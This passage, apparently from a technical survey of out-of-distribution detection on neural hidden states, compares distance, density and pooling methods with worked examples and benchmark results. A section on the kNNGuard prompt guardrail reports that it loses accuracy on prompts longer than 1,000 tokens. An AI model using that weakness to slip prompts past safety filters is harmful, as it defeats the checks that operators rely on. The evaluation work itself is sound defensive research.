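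These enormous changes in log-density are a reason to use the score only for ranking. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that the density estimate approaches the true density as the reference set grows, but the error bound contains the term (k/n)^(1/(d−1)). For 512-dimensional states with k = 50 and n = 50,000, this term is 0.987, and halving it would take 2^511 times as many examples. The estimate may be much better if the states lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, as they plausibly do, but the main evidence for kNN is still experimental.

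They also prove that thresholding the distance gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier using the estimated density, if OOD states are spread evenly over the region where familiar states are rare. Near-OOD data probably violates this assumption because it gathers close to the reference set. The best ranking then depends on the ratio between the OOD and reference densities, which is also the idea behind relative Mahalanobis distance. A nearest-neighbour version would subtract the log-distance to a background set from the log-distance to the reference set.

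### An example with two clusters

As the earlier example showed, a single Gaussian fitted to two groups can give the empty space between them a typical score. The kNN score avoids this mistake. Suppose the reference points are −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6, and the new points are 0 and 5.5. The example omits normalisation, which in one dimension would turn every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1.

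The mean of the reference points is 0 and their variance is about 25.7. MD is therefore 0 for the point 0 and 5.5²/25.7 = 1.18 for 5.5. The fitted Gaussian's density is about 1.8 times as high at 0 as at 5.5, although no reference point is within 4 units of 0.

With k = 2, the kNN score is 4 for the point 0 and 0.5 for the point 5.5. In one dimension V = 2, so the estimated densities are 2/(6 × 2 × 4) = 0.04 and 2/(6 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.33. The distance is eight times larger at 0 than at 5.5, and the estimated density is eight times lower.

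Class labels would fix the Gaussian model's problem if they matched the clusters. With the negative points in one class and the positive points in another, the class means are −5 and 5 and the shared variance is 2/3. The distance to the nearest class is 37.5 for the point 0 and 0.38 for 5.5. But if each class contained points from both clusters, the class means could both lie near 0, and the point 0 would again get a small distance.

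A text generator usually has no such labels, because its training examples are pairs of texts. Grouping the examples by topic would help only if their hidden states cluster by topic rather than by something else, such as length or style.

### Choosing k

In the same example, k = 4 would reverse the ranking. Each cluster has only three points, so the fourth neighbour of 5.5 is −4, at a distance of 9.5, while the fourth neighbour of 0 is only 5 away. When k exceeds the number of reference examples in a genuine group, inputs that belong to that group can look unfamiliar.

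A very small k makes the score sensitive to stray examples. If the reference set also contained a single mistaken point at 0, a new input at 0 would score 0 with k = 1, but still 4 with k = 2.

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and used a validation procedure from earlier work to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th. Comparing values of k by detection performance requires some stand-in for unfamiliar data.

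### How kNN compared with Mahalanobis distance on images

On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, kNN had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for MD. MD was better on three of the five OOD collections but much worse on the other two. It accepted 9% of the house numbers, compared with 28% for kNN, but 84% of a collection of scene photographs, compared with 48% for kNN.

The gap was larger on ImageNet, where MD had an AUROC of 0.555 and kNN had 0.844. Sun and colleagues suggest that the assumption of a Gaussian for each class is less plausible with 1,000 classes and more varied images. But a score computed from the classifier's outputs did slightly better than kNN, with an AUROC of 0.862.

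The training method mattered as much as the choice of score. Contrastive training, which pulls the states of examples from the same class together, reduced kNN's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. The error rate was higher on near-OOD data. With the same network, kNN accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 photographs as in-distribution, and MD accepted 46%.

### Memory and search time

A kNN detector has to store every reference state, so its memory use grows with the size of the reference set. The translation model from the earlier sections has 100,000 reference examples and 512-dimensional states. At four bytes per number, these states occupy about 205 megabytes, while a covariance matrix occupies about 1 megabyte. A million 2,048-dimensional states, roughly the size of the ImageNet experiment, occupy about 8 gigabytes.

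An exact search also compares the new state with every stored one. For the translator, this takes about 51 million multiplications per input, while MD with one Gaussian takes about 260,000.

Running times depend heavily on the software and hardware. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per image for the classifier alone, 10 with kNN and 36 with MD. The MD detector had to check 1,000 class means, which may explain why it was slower. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite order on text, where scoring the CLINC150 test set took 7.0 seconds with kNN and 0.6 with MD.

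Approximate search can reduce the time. A typical method sorts the stored states into cells in advance and searches only the cells nearest to the new state, so it may miss some true neighbours. If the method computes distances exactly for the states it does search, these misses can raise the k-th distance but never lower it. The threshold should therefore be set using distances from the same approximate search. Sun and colleagues point out that such methods can search billions of vectors in milliseconds, but they used exact search in their experiments.

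Subsampling saves both memory and time. Keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet states and reducing k from 1,000 to 10 raised the FPR95 of the contrastively trained network only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the search added no measurable time. The FPR95 changed little because the density formula depends on k/n, which stayed the same.

The smaller sample makes the estimate noisier. The number of states in a ball fluctuates by about √k, which is 3% of k at k = 1,000 and 32% at k = 10. But a 32% error shifts the log-density by about 0.3, while doubling the distance in 20 dimensions shifts it by 14. Subsampling is riskier when the reference set contains small groups, because a 1% sample will often include none of the texts in a group of 50.

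A detector can also replace the stored states with a smaller set of cluster centres. Gulati and colleagues score an input by how badly a non-negative mixture of nearby centres reconstructs its state. On CLINC150, storing 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 states reduced storage by 87% and gave a slightly higher AUROC than kNN (0.982 compared with 0.979). Learning separate centres for each class gave no improvement on this dataset. It also raised the scoring time from 0.6 to 86 seconds because their code processed the classes one at a time.

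### Gaussian mixtures and kernel density estimates

A Gaussian mixture also handles several clusters, and it stores only a few means and covariances. Its density is a weighted sum of M Gaussians:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_M N(z; μ_M, Σ_M),

where the weights π add up to 1. The fitting procedure looks for the weights, means and covariances that make the reference states as probable as possible. It alternates between estimating how likely each state is to belong to each Gaussian and recomputing the Gaussians from those estimates. With M = 2, the example above gives two narrow Gaussians near −5 and 5 and almost no density at 0.

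Someone still has to choose M, and estimating each full covariance matrix takes many examples. Diagonal covariances have fewer parameters but ignore correlations between coordinates. The objective also has a degenerate solution in which a Gaussian centred on one reference state shrinks and the density there grows without limit, so practical methods impose a minimum variance.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted mixtures of 20 to 50 diagonal Gaussians to the hidden states of image classifiers, choosing the number of components on held-out familiar data. In five of six comparisons, the mixture detected OOD images worse than a single diagonal Gaussian. The mixture presumably fitted familiar states better than the single Gaussian did, and if so, a better fit doesn't guarantee better detection.

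Kernel density estimation avoids choosing the number of clusters by putting a Gaussian bump on every reference state and averaging the bumps. It fails because of the bumps' width, since narrow bumps leave almost every new state in an apparently empty region and wide ones blur the clusters together. Järve and colleagues found that it performed close to chance on most of their tests, even though it uses much the same information as kNN. One likely reason for the difference is that the kNN detector first normalises the states to unit length.

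### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a new state with the density around its neighbours, which is useful when some groups of reference texts are tightly packed and others are loose. Suppose the reference points are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 10, 12 and 14. A new point at 0.7 is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, and a new point at 11 is 1 from its nearest neighbours, so kNN with k = 1 ranks 11 as more unfamiliar.

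LOF in effect divides each of these distances by the neighbour's own spacing. The neighbour of 0.7 is 0.1 from the next reference point, which gives a ratio of 5. The neighbours of 11 are 2 from the next one, which gives 0.5. LOF therefore ranks 0.7 as the outlier. The full method averages over k neighbours and smooths very short distances. Values well above 1 indicate an outlier.

The division also discards the absolute density of the reference data. If the reference set contained three stray points at 100, 200 and 300, a new point at 150 would have a ratio of 50/100 = 0.5 and be scored as ordinary. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, LOF had an AUROC of 0.935 and an FPR95 of 40%, compared with 0.979 and 11% for kNN.

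### Normalizing flows on hidden states

A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that turns the reference states into something close to a standard Gaussian. It then computes the density of a new state as

log p(z) = log N(f(z); 0, I) + log |det J(z)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The second term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around z. Training adjusts f to maximise the average of log p over the reference states.

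MD corresponds to the simplest flow, in which f subtracts the mean and whitens the states. The correction for stretching is then the same everywhere, and the flow models the states as a single Gaussian. Flows are more flexible when the stretching varies from place to place.

Because f is smooth and invertible, it can't split one connected region into two, so a flow fitted to separate clusters tends to leave a thin bridge of density between them. An unfamiliar input on that bridge looks more familiar than it should. If f stretches space strongly around a state, the correction term can also give that state a high density even though f sends it far from the centre of the Gaussian.

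There is little clean evidence on flows fitted to hidden states. Järve and colleagues note that many earlier studies of feature densities also trained the underlying network with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch distances. This may improve the hidden states themselves, so the results don't isolate the contribution of the density model. They add that one study of flows avoided this problem but did not compare them with the leading detectors on a common benchmark.

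### Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD (support vector data description) learns a boundary around familiar data without estimating a density. It trains a network φ to map the reference examples close to a fixed point c, by minimising the average of

‖φ(zᵢ) − c‖²

over the reference set. The score of a new input is its squared distance to c. One version also learns a radius that encloses most of the reference examples, and flags whatever falls outside. In the original method φ reads the raw input, but one can also train a small φ on stored hidden states.

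For the two-cluster example, φ(x) = x² with c = 25 works well because it maps both clusters to the same region around 25. The point 5.5 maps to 30.25, about 5 from the centre, while 0 maps to 0, which is 25 away. However, φ(x) = 25 for every x reduces the average distance to zero, but can't detect outliers because it gives every input the same score. This failure is called collapse. Implementations guard against it by fixing c before training and removing the constant terms from the network, which makes it harder for the network to produce the same output for every input.

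Even without full collapse, the objective favours discarding any variation among the familiar examples, and unfamiliar inputs may differ along those same directions. The distance to c also has no fixed relation to density, because φ can map a dense region and an empty one to the same place.

Sun and colleagues tested the one-class support vector machine, an older method that, like Deep SVDD, draws a boundary around familiar data. They did not test Deep SVDD itself. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the one-class support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.652 and kNN had 0.979.

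### Diffusion models fitted to features

A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and one can obtain a density from what it learns. Järve and colleagues fitted such a model to the 512-dimensional hidden states of an image classifier, in these steps:

1. Rescale the reference states so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Add random noise of varying strength to each state, and train a second network to predict the noise from the noisy state. The objective is to minimise the average squared error of the prediction.
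3. For a new state, follow the smooth path that the trained network defines from the state to pure noise.
4. Take the Gaussian log-density at the end of the path, and add a correction for how much the path stretched or compressed space along the way.

The result is in effect a flow made of many small steps, and it gives the exact log-density of the fitted model, apart from numerical error. They also tried a simpler score that uses only the Gaussian log-density at the end of the path.

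The table compares these scores with kNN and the simpler density models. Each cell gives the AUROC for near OOD and then far OOD.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |
| Diffusion model, full density | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Diffusion model, end of path only | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
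| Single diagonal Gaussian | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 / 0.648 | 0.636 / 0.751 | 0.649 / 0.658 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 / 0.608 | 0.553 / 0.553 | 0.507 / 0.508 |

The diffusion model came close to kNN on CIFAR-10 but never beat it, and on ImageNet-200 it did worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or needed longer training. On CIFAR-100, the model also gave familiar test images visibly lower densities than training images, which suggests overfitting. Training it took more than three hours on a GPU for each CIFAR dataset and about 19 hours for ImageNet-200, while fitting a Gaussian took under a minute on a laptop CPU.

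Giving the diffusion model class labels changed its AUROC by only about 0.001 on the CIFAR sets and lowered it on ImageNet-200. This is encouraging for text generators, where class labels aren't available.

The experiment tested whether density works better on hidden states than on pixels. Earlier studies had found that generative models trained on pixels often assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Järve and colleagues proposed that this happens because pixel densities depend heavily on low-level details. The CIFAR results are consistent with this idea, but Järve and colleagues didn't train a pixel model for comparison, so their conclusion about pixels rests on the earlier studies. The ImageNet-200 result also shows that switching to hidden states doesn't always work.

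The choice of space matters because a new coordinate system can change which of two points has the lower density. Suppose the density is 0.4 at one point and 0.1 at another. If the new coordinates expand volume eightfold around the first point and leave it unchanged around the second, the densities become 0.05 and 0.1, although the coordinates contain exactly the same information as before. A low density therefore marks an input as unusual only relative to a particular representation.

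### kNNGuard

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, July 2026) uses nearest neighbours for a different purpose. It describes a guardrail, a filter that decides whether a chatbot should accept a prompt. The guardrail compares the prompt's hidden states with two labelled banks, one of 50 safe prompts and one of 50 unsafe prompts. For some uses, the labels are on-topic and off-topic instead.

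Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation. The system takes the last token's hidden state at nine layers, rescales each coordinate using the two banks, and normalises the result to unit length. At each layer it finds the 13 nearest of the 100 stored prompts by cosine distance. These neighbours then vote, with closer ones counting for more:

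score = (sum of yᵢ/dᵢ) / (sum of 1/dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, and yᵢ is 1 if that neighbour is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The system averages the votes across layers, giving more weight to layers that separate the banks well. It then combines the result with a similar vote based on a separate sentence-embedding model.

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a page from the security company that co-developed the system, gives an average F1 of 87.4% across six kinds of prompt. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the system flagged. Building the 100-prompt bank took about eight seconds, while fine-tuning a classifier on nearly 14,000 prompts took about seven hours. Jailbreaks and other security tests were harder than tests of separating on-topic from off-topic prompts.

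kNNGuard is a classifier and does not detect novelty. Doubling every distance in the formula leaves the score unchanged. If 10 of the 13 neighbours are unsafe and all are equally far away, the score is 10/13, or 0.77, whether that distance is 0.1 or 0.9. A prompt unlike anything in either bank can still get a confident verdict. The unsafe bank also tells the system what to look for, while a novelty detector has only familiar examples.

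Ronchetti measured the consequence on the task of deciding whether a passage supports an answer, using banks of short examples only. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, the hidden-state vote had an AUROC of 0.995 on short inputs and 0.598 on inputs longer than 1,000 tokens. The average distance to the 13 nearest neighbours rose from 0.706 on the short inputs to 0.869 on the long ones. The larger distances indicated that the long inputs were unfamiliar, but the division in the vote removed that information.

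If the system thresholded only the distance to the safe bank, it would become a novelty detector, much like the method Ganguly and colleagues fitted to safe prompts. Ronchetti instead kept the classifier and gave it separate banks of longer examples. On long prompts in a content-moderation test, this raised the hidden-state vote's AUROC, averaged across two models, from 0.554 to 0.722.

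## Choosing the layer and pooling the tokens

kNNGuard uses the state of a prompt's last token at nine layers, while Ren and colleagues average the final-layer states of all tokens. Every detector needs some choice of this kind, because a network computes one vector per token at each layer and the scores described so far take a single vector. The standard version of RoBERTa has 12 layers and 768-dimensional states, so a text of 200 tokens produces 2,400 vectors, or about 1.8 million numbers. Reducing these to 768 numbers discards most of the information, and no distance score can detect a difference that this step has removed.

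### Using a single token

BERT-type classifiers put a classification token at the start of every text. Its last-layer state feeds the part of the network that predicts the class, and it was the usual input to MD on text classifiers. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that fine-tuning shapes this state for classification, which may not suit OOD detection. For example, a network can classify film reviews correctly while recording little about their length or style, which may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar text.

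A decoder-only model can't use a token at the start in this way, because each state depends only on the current token and the ones before it. Only the last token's state depends on the whole text, so *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes it as containing a summary of the text. But the model also uses this state to predict the next token, so it may reflect what is likely to come next more than what came before.

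The last token seems to work best when training has given it a job similar to the classification token's. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares ways of computing MD on Gemma, an open decoder-only model, and on a version fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The last token of the fine-tuned version clearly beat every other combination. The paper attributes this partly to the fine-tuning, which put the classifier on the last token, and partly to the last token being the only one that depends on the whole text. The second reason applies equally to the original Gemma, so it can't explain why fine-tuning helped.

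### Averaging over tokens

Averaging hidden states over tokens avoids relying on a single position. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) suggests averaging either the last-layer encoder states or the last-layer decoder states of the generated tokens. The encoder average leaves out padding, the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long. Otherwise, a text's score could change with the length of the other texts in its batch.

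Averaging makes a small shift easier to detect if all tokens share it. Suppose the tokens of a 200-token text vary independently along some direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean then has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A shift of 0.5 in every token moves the mean by 0.5, or about seven of its standard deviations. But if a single token shifts by 10, the mean moves by only 0.05, less than one of its standard deviations. Tokens in real text are correlated, so the benefit for shared shifts is smaller than this calculation suggests.

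Text length can also affect the score. If tokens are independent, a mean over 50 tokens has four times the variance of a mean over 200, so a detector fitted to long texts would tend to give short texts high scores even if each of their tokens were ordinary.

Maximum pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. This preserves a strong signal from a single token but makes the result sensitive to stray values. No pooling method is best for every purpose. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found that the last token worked best for measuring how strongly texts expressed environmental themes, while maximum pooling worked best for social and governance themes. In the Gemma comparison, which covered the different task of detecting unfamiliar texts, the last token worked best.

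### Averaging over layers

The last layer is the default in much of this work, but *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) found that it is rarely the best layer for text classifiers. Choosing the best one directly would require examples of the unfamiliar texts. Chen and colleagues avoid this choice by averaging over all tokens and all layers, a method they call Avg-Avg. If hᵢⱼ is the state of token j at layer i, for n tokens and L layers, the text's vector is

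z = (1 / Ln) × (the sum of hᵢⱼ over all layers i and tokens j).

They then apply MD as usual.

The table gives their results for RoBERTa, averaged over four classification datasets. The measure is FAR95, a false-alarm rate similar to FPR95, so lower is better.

| State used | Last layer | Mean over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 17.42% | 13.26% |
| Mean over tokens | 14.82% | 3.12% |

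Each kind of averaging helped a little alone, but using both helped far more than the sum of their separate gains. The paper is best known for improving on the previous best method by 9.33 percentage points, from 12.45% to 3.12%. That method also used MD, but on a network trained with an additional objective. The gain over plain MD on the classification token was 14.3 points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Avg-Avg retains general information about language that fine-tuning removes from the classification token. They tested this by training small classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from its vector. Accuracy for sentence length rose from 49% with the classification token to 91% with Avg-Avg, and accuracy for several grammatical properties also rose.

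Avg-Avg improved detection mostly when the unfamiliar texts differed from the training data in style or source. For a network trained on short film reviews, it raised the AUROC for detecting reviews from the film website IMDB from 0.699 to 0.976. When the unfamiliar texts came from the same source and only their categories were new, the gains were tiny. On news articles, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.838. Since IMDB reviews differ from the training reviews in length as well as style, the detector may have relied partly on length.

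### TRUSTED and data depth

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) also averages over layers but replaces MD with data depth. A depth function measures how central a point is within a distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a low depth marks an input as unfamiliar. The paper's detector, TRUSTED, computes the depth of the layer-averaged state among the training examples of the class the network predicts.

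In one dimension, a simple depth is the share of reference points below the new point or the share above it, whichever is smaller. It is 0.5 at the median and 0 outside the range of the data. A common extension to more dimensions, halfspace depth, takes the smallest such share over all possible directions, but finding the minimum is difficult in high dimensions. TRUSTED uses integrated rank-weighted depth, which averages over directions instead:

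1. Draw random directions u₁, …, u_m, each a vector of length 1.
2. Project the reference states and the new state onto each direction by taking dot products.
3. For each direction, find the shares of reference states on the two sides of the new state, and keep the smaller share.
4. Average these m shares.

The calculation doesn't require a covariance matrix or assume a Gaussian distribution. It also limits the influence of outliers in the reference set, because it uses only which side each reference state falls on, not its distance.

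Depth can still fail when the reference states form separate clusters. With the earlier reference points −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6, a new point at 0 has three points on each side and gets the highest possible depth, 0.5. A new point at 5.5 has only one point above it, so its depth is 1/6. Computing depth within the predicted class can fix this. If that class contains only 4, 5 and 6, the point at 0 has depth 0 and the point at 5.5 has depth 1/3.

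Unlike MD, depth doesn't rescale each direction by its variance. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, (2, 0) and (0, 2) have MDs of 1 and 16, but their depths are about 0.20 and 0.19 if the reference states are Gaussian. The depths are close because most random directions mix both coordinates, so the first coordinate's larger variance hides the deviation in the second. Depth therefore avoids magnifying noise in low-variance directions, but it can miss real differences there.

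Colombo and colleagues tested both scores on three BERT-type networks and four training datasets, using several random seeds and training checkpoints. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | Last layer | All layers, joined end to end | Mean over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.812 |
| Depth | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.970 |

Depth was slightly worse than MD on the last layer, so averaging over layers was essential to TRUSTED's success. Averaging made MD much worse in TRUSTED's experiments, but Chen and colleagues found that it improved MD. Both teams used the same four training datasets and included RoBERTa among their networks.

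Colombo and colleagues suggest that the layer-averaged states don't follow a Gaussian distribution closely enough for MD. This can't be the whole explanation, because MD worked very well on the averaged states in the other study. How each team fitted MD may matter more. Colombo and colleagues fitted it only to examples of the predicted class, which leaves fewer examples for estimating each covariance matrix. They also included networks from early in fine-tuning. Neither paper isolates these factors, so a detector that combines layer averaging with MD needs to be tested on the model it will be used with.

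### Giving layers different weights

A plain average gives every layer the same weight, but this doesn't give every layer the same influence. If one layer's states vary ten times as much as another's, they contribute most of the variation in the average. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, use a weighted sum instead:

z = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_L z_L,

where zᵢ is the input's vector at layer i and aᵢ is a calculated importance weight. They then compute MD on z. Putting all the weight on the last layer gives the usual method, and equal weights give the plain average. Wei and colleagues report that their mixture improved detection both with and without fine-tuning. Their tests are on images, so they don't settle which weights would suit text.

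One can also compute a score at every layer and combine the scores. Lee and colleagues did this for images, and *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* does it for text without using OOD examples to choose the weights. Deviations at different layers can't cancel out, as they can when the hidden states are averaged. If a state deviates by +3 along some direction at one layer and −3 at another, the average state has no deviation along that direction, but both layers' distances are large.

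### How averaging hides anomalies

Tokens can cancel in the same way when they are averaged. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with texts of two tokens, each with a two-dimensional state. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The tokens deviate from these positions by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

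The four positions are clearly separate, but both kinds of text average to a point near (0, 0), with the same amount of noise. MD on the averages does no better than chance. kNN, depth or any other score on the averages would do no better, because the two sets of averages have the same distribution.

One remedy is to score each token and then average the scores. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with Mahalanobis distance, using a mean and covariance fitted to individual tokens. It takes its reference tokens from high-quality model responses because a large model's full training data is usually unavailable.

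This would solve the two-token example. Familiar tokens have a variance of about 2 along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), but only 0.01 along the other diagonal. A token at (1, 1) scores about 1, while a token at (−1, 1) scores 200. More generally, the average of the token scores equals the MD of the average token plus a term that measures how widely the text's tokens spread around their average. Averaging the states before scoring discards the information about this spread.

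However, scoring tokens separately can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar tokens. Every familiar text has one token near each of the two positions, but suppose a new text has both tokens near (1, 1). Each token scores about 1, so the text looks ordinary. MD on averaged states would detect it easily, because its average is near (1, 1) and familiar averages have a variance of only 0.005 in each coordinate, which gives a score of 400.

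### Attention pooling in AP-OOD

AP-OOD learns how to weight the tokens. Hofmann and colleagues start by writing MD as a sum over directions,

MD(z̄) = (w₁·z̄ − w₁·μ)² + … + (w_d·z̄ − w_d·μ)²,

where z̄ is the mean over tokens. This is the earlier sum over eigenvectors, with each vector wⱼ pointing along one eigenvector and having length 1/√λⱼ, where λⱼ is the variance in that direction.

They then replace the mean with attention pooling, a weighted average in which each direction has its own weights. For direction w, token s gets a weight proportional to

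exp(β w·z_s),

and the weights within a text add up to 1. The vector w is called a query, and it serves both to choose the weights and to measure the deviation. The constant β controls how uneven the weights are. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, while a very large β selects the token with the largest dot product with w.

The detector computes a score in four steps:

1. For each query, compute the weights of the text's tokens.
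2. Take the weighted average of the dot products w·z_s.
3. Subtract the corresponding average for the reference set, which comes from pooling all its tokens together as if they were one long text.
4. Square the difference, and add up the squares over all queries.

In the two-token example with w = (1, 1), β = 1 and no noise, the dot products in a familiar text are 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average is 1.93. The reference set has the same two kinds of token in equal numbers, so its average is also 1.93 and the squared difference is 0. In an unfamiliar text, both dot products are 0, so the average is 0 and the squared difference is 3.7. At β = 0, all these averages would be 0, and the squared difference would be 0 for both kinds of text.

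A single query can miss some outliers. A text with both tokens near (1, 1) has an average of 2, close to the reference value of 1.93. But a second query at (−1, −1), whose reference value is also 1.93, gives this text an average of −2, for a squared difference of 15.4. AP-OOD therefore uses many such calculations, called heads. A head can also have several queries, with weights over all token–query pairs.

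### Training the queries

The language model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the queries. With one query per head and M heads, the loss is

the average of d² over the reference texts − (log ‖w₁‖² + … + log ‖w_M‖²),

where d² is the score from step 4. The first term favours queries for which familiar texts deviate little from the reference value. Shrinking every query to zero would make all deviations zero, much like the collapse in Deep SVDD. The logarithms prevent this because the loss grows without limit as any query approaches zero. After training they are constants, so d² alone determines how the detector ranks inputs.

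Hofmann and colleagues prove that the score becomes MD on averaged states when β = 0 and the number of heads equals the number of dimensions, assuming that all texts are equally long. But the proof concerns the formula, and training at β = 0 doesn't necessarily find the same weights as fitting a covariance matrix. For a query of length a along a direction with variance λ, the loss is

a²λ − log a²,

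which is smallest at a² = 1/λ, exactly the weight that MD uses. The loss at that point is 1 + log λ, so every head does best along the direction with the least variance. Nothing in the loss makes different heads cover different directions, as the eigenvectors in MD do. This may partly explain why the β = 0 version had an average AUROC of 0.841 on the summariser's inputs, compared with 0.884 for ordinary MD.

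With attention, the loss can have several minima, and heads that start in different places can converge to different ones. In the two-token example, the loss has a minimum near each of the two familiar token positions. Hofmann and colleagues based the attention weights in that example on distance instead of the dot product because distance works better in few dimensions, though the dot product worked much better on real text.

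On the summariser's inputs, the full method had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best competitor using averaged states. The improvement may come from combining many patterns across the text, since the heads attended to different tokens. When Hofmann and colleagues inspected the attention weights on generated summaries, they could rarely trace a text's unfamiliarity to one token or a small group.

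### Adding outlier examples

The basic version of AP-OOD trains only on familiar texts, but Hofmann and colleagues still used web pages from C4 as stand-in outliers to choose β and the numbers of heads and queries. If such examples are available, AP-OOD can also train on them. It then treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is familiar. A familiar text contributes d² to the loss, and an outlier contributes

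−log(1 − exp(−d²)),

multiplied by a constant that sets how much outliers count. An outlier with d² = 0.01 adds 4.6 before this multiplication, while one with d² = 3 adds only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on outliers that still look familiar. These examples also prevent collapse, so this version drops the logarithms of the query lengths.

Hofmann and colleagues could not compute relative Mahalanobis distance with fewer than 1,024 outliers as background data because the covariance matrix was singular, whereas AP-OOD improved even with fewer outliers. They caution that the outliers determine the detector's boundary, which may be in the wrong place if later unfamiliar texts are of a different kind.

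## Results on text classifiers and why they vary with the representation

The main tests of distance scores on text classifiers date from 2021 to 2023. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of unfamiliar text each team used. One team found that fine-tuning was crucial for detecting unfamiliar requests with Mahalanobis distance (MD), while another detected unfamiliar texts almost perfectly without fine-tuning and did worse with it.

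### Requests that a digital assistant can't handle

In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues tested MD on classifiers that sort a user's request by intent, such as sending a text message or asking about the weather. They used three collections:

- CLINC150 includes 1,000 test requests that fit none of its 150 intents.
- ROSTD has 12 intents. Its OOD requests are mostly subjective, vague or emotional.
- SNIPS has seven intents and no OOD requests, so the team left some intents out of the training data and treated those as OOD.

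They fine-tuned each network on the familiar intents and compared MD with two other scores. One was the classifier's highest output probability (softmax confidence). The other was a likelihood ratio between two language models, one trained on the familiar requests and the other on the same requests with random noise added.

The table gives the AUROC and then the FPR95, averaged over ten runs. The CNN is a convolutional network, an older design without RoBERTa's pre-training.

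| Network and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MD | 0.984 / 7.3% | 0.998 / 1.0% | 0.976 / 11.2% |
| RoBERTa, softmax confidence | 0.971 / 12.5% | 0.993 / 1.8% | 0.953 / 18.2% |
| CNN, MD | 0.952 / 27.8% | 0.981 / 7.8% | 0.871 / 37.8% |
| CNN, softmax confidence | 0.941 / 24.4% | 0.952 / 32.5% | 0.937 / 20.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.914 / 39.9% | 0.977 / 9.3% | 0.835 / 58.1% |

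MD on RoBERTa gave the best result on every collection. Its lead over the likelihood ratio is hard to interpret, because the two language models used for the ratio were also of an older design. Softmax confidence on the same RoBERTa network is a fairer comparison, and MD's gain over it was smaller but consistent. With the CNN, MD did clearly worse than softmax confidence on SNIPS, so MD's success depended partly on the network.

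Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, made softmax confidence a worse detector but hardly affected MD.

Some of the remaining errors came from the benchmark's labels. For example, CLINC150 labels a request for today's weather forecast as OOD, although it has a weather intent. Others were real mistakes about closely related requests. The classifier was trained on an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message. The SNIPS results also varied a lot, with an FPR95 of 11.2% and a standard deviation of 10.5 points. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute this variation to splits that treat one of two similar intents as in-distribution and the other as OOD.

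### Detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, did not fine-tune the model on the reference set. They ran the reference texts through RoBERTa as released, then applied MD and the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score to the hidden states. MD still used the class labels to compute its means.

Their main reference set was 20NewsGroups, which contains posts to online discussion groups on 20 topics. They tested it against seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions, news headlines and the 1,000 out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. Both scores gave an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven. On the seventh, IMDB film reviews, MD gave an AUROC of 0.990.

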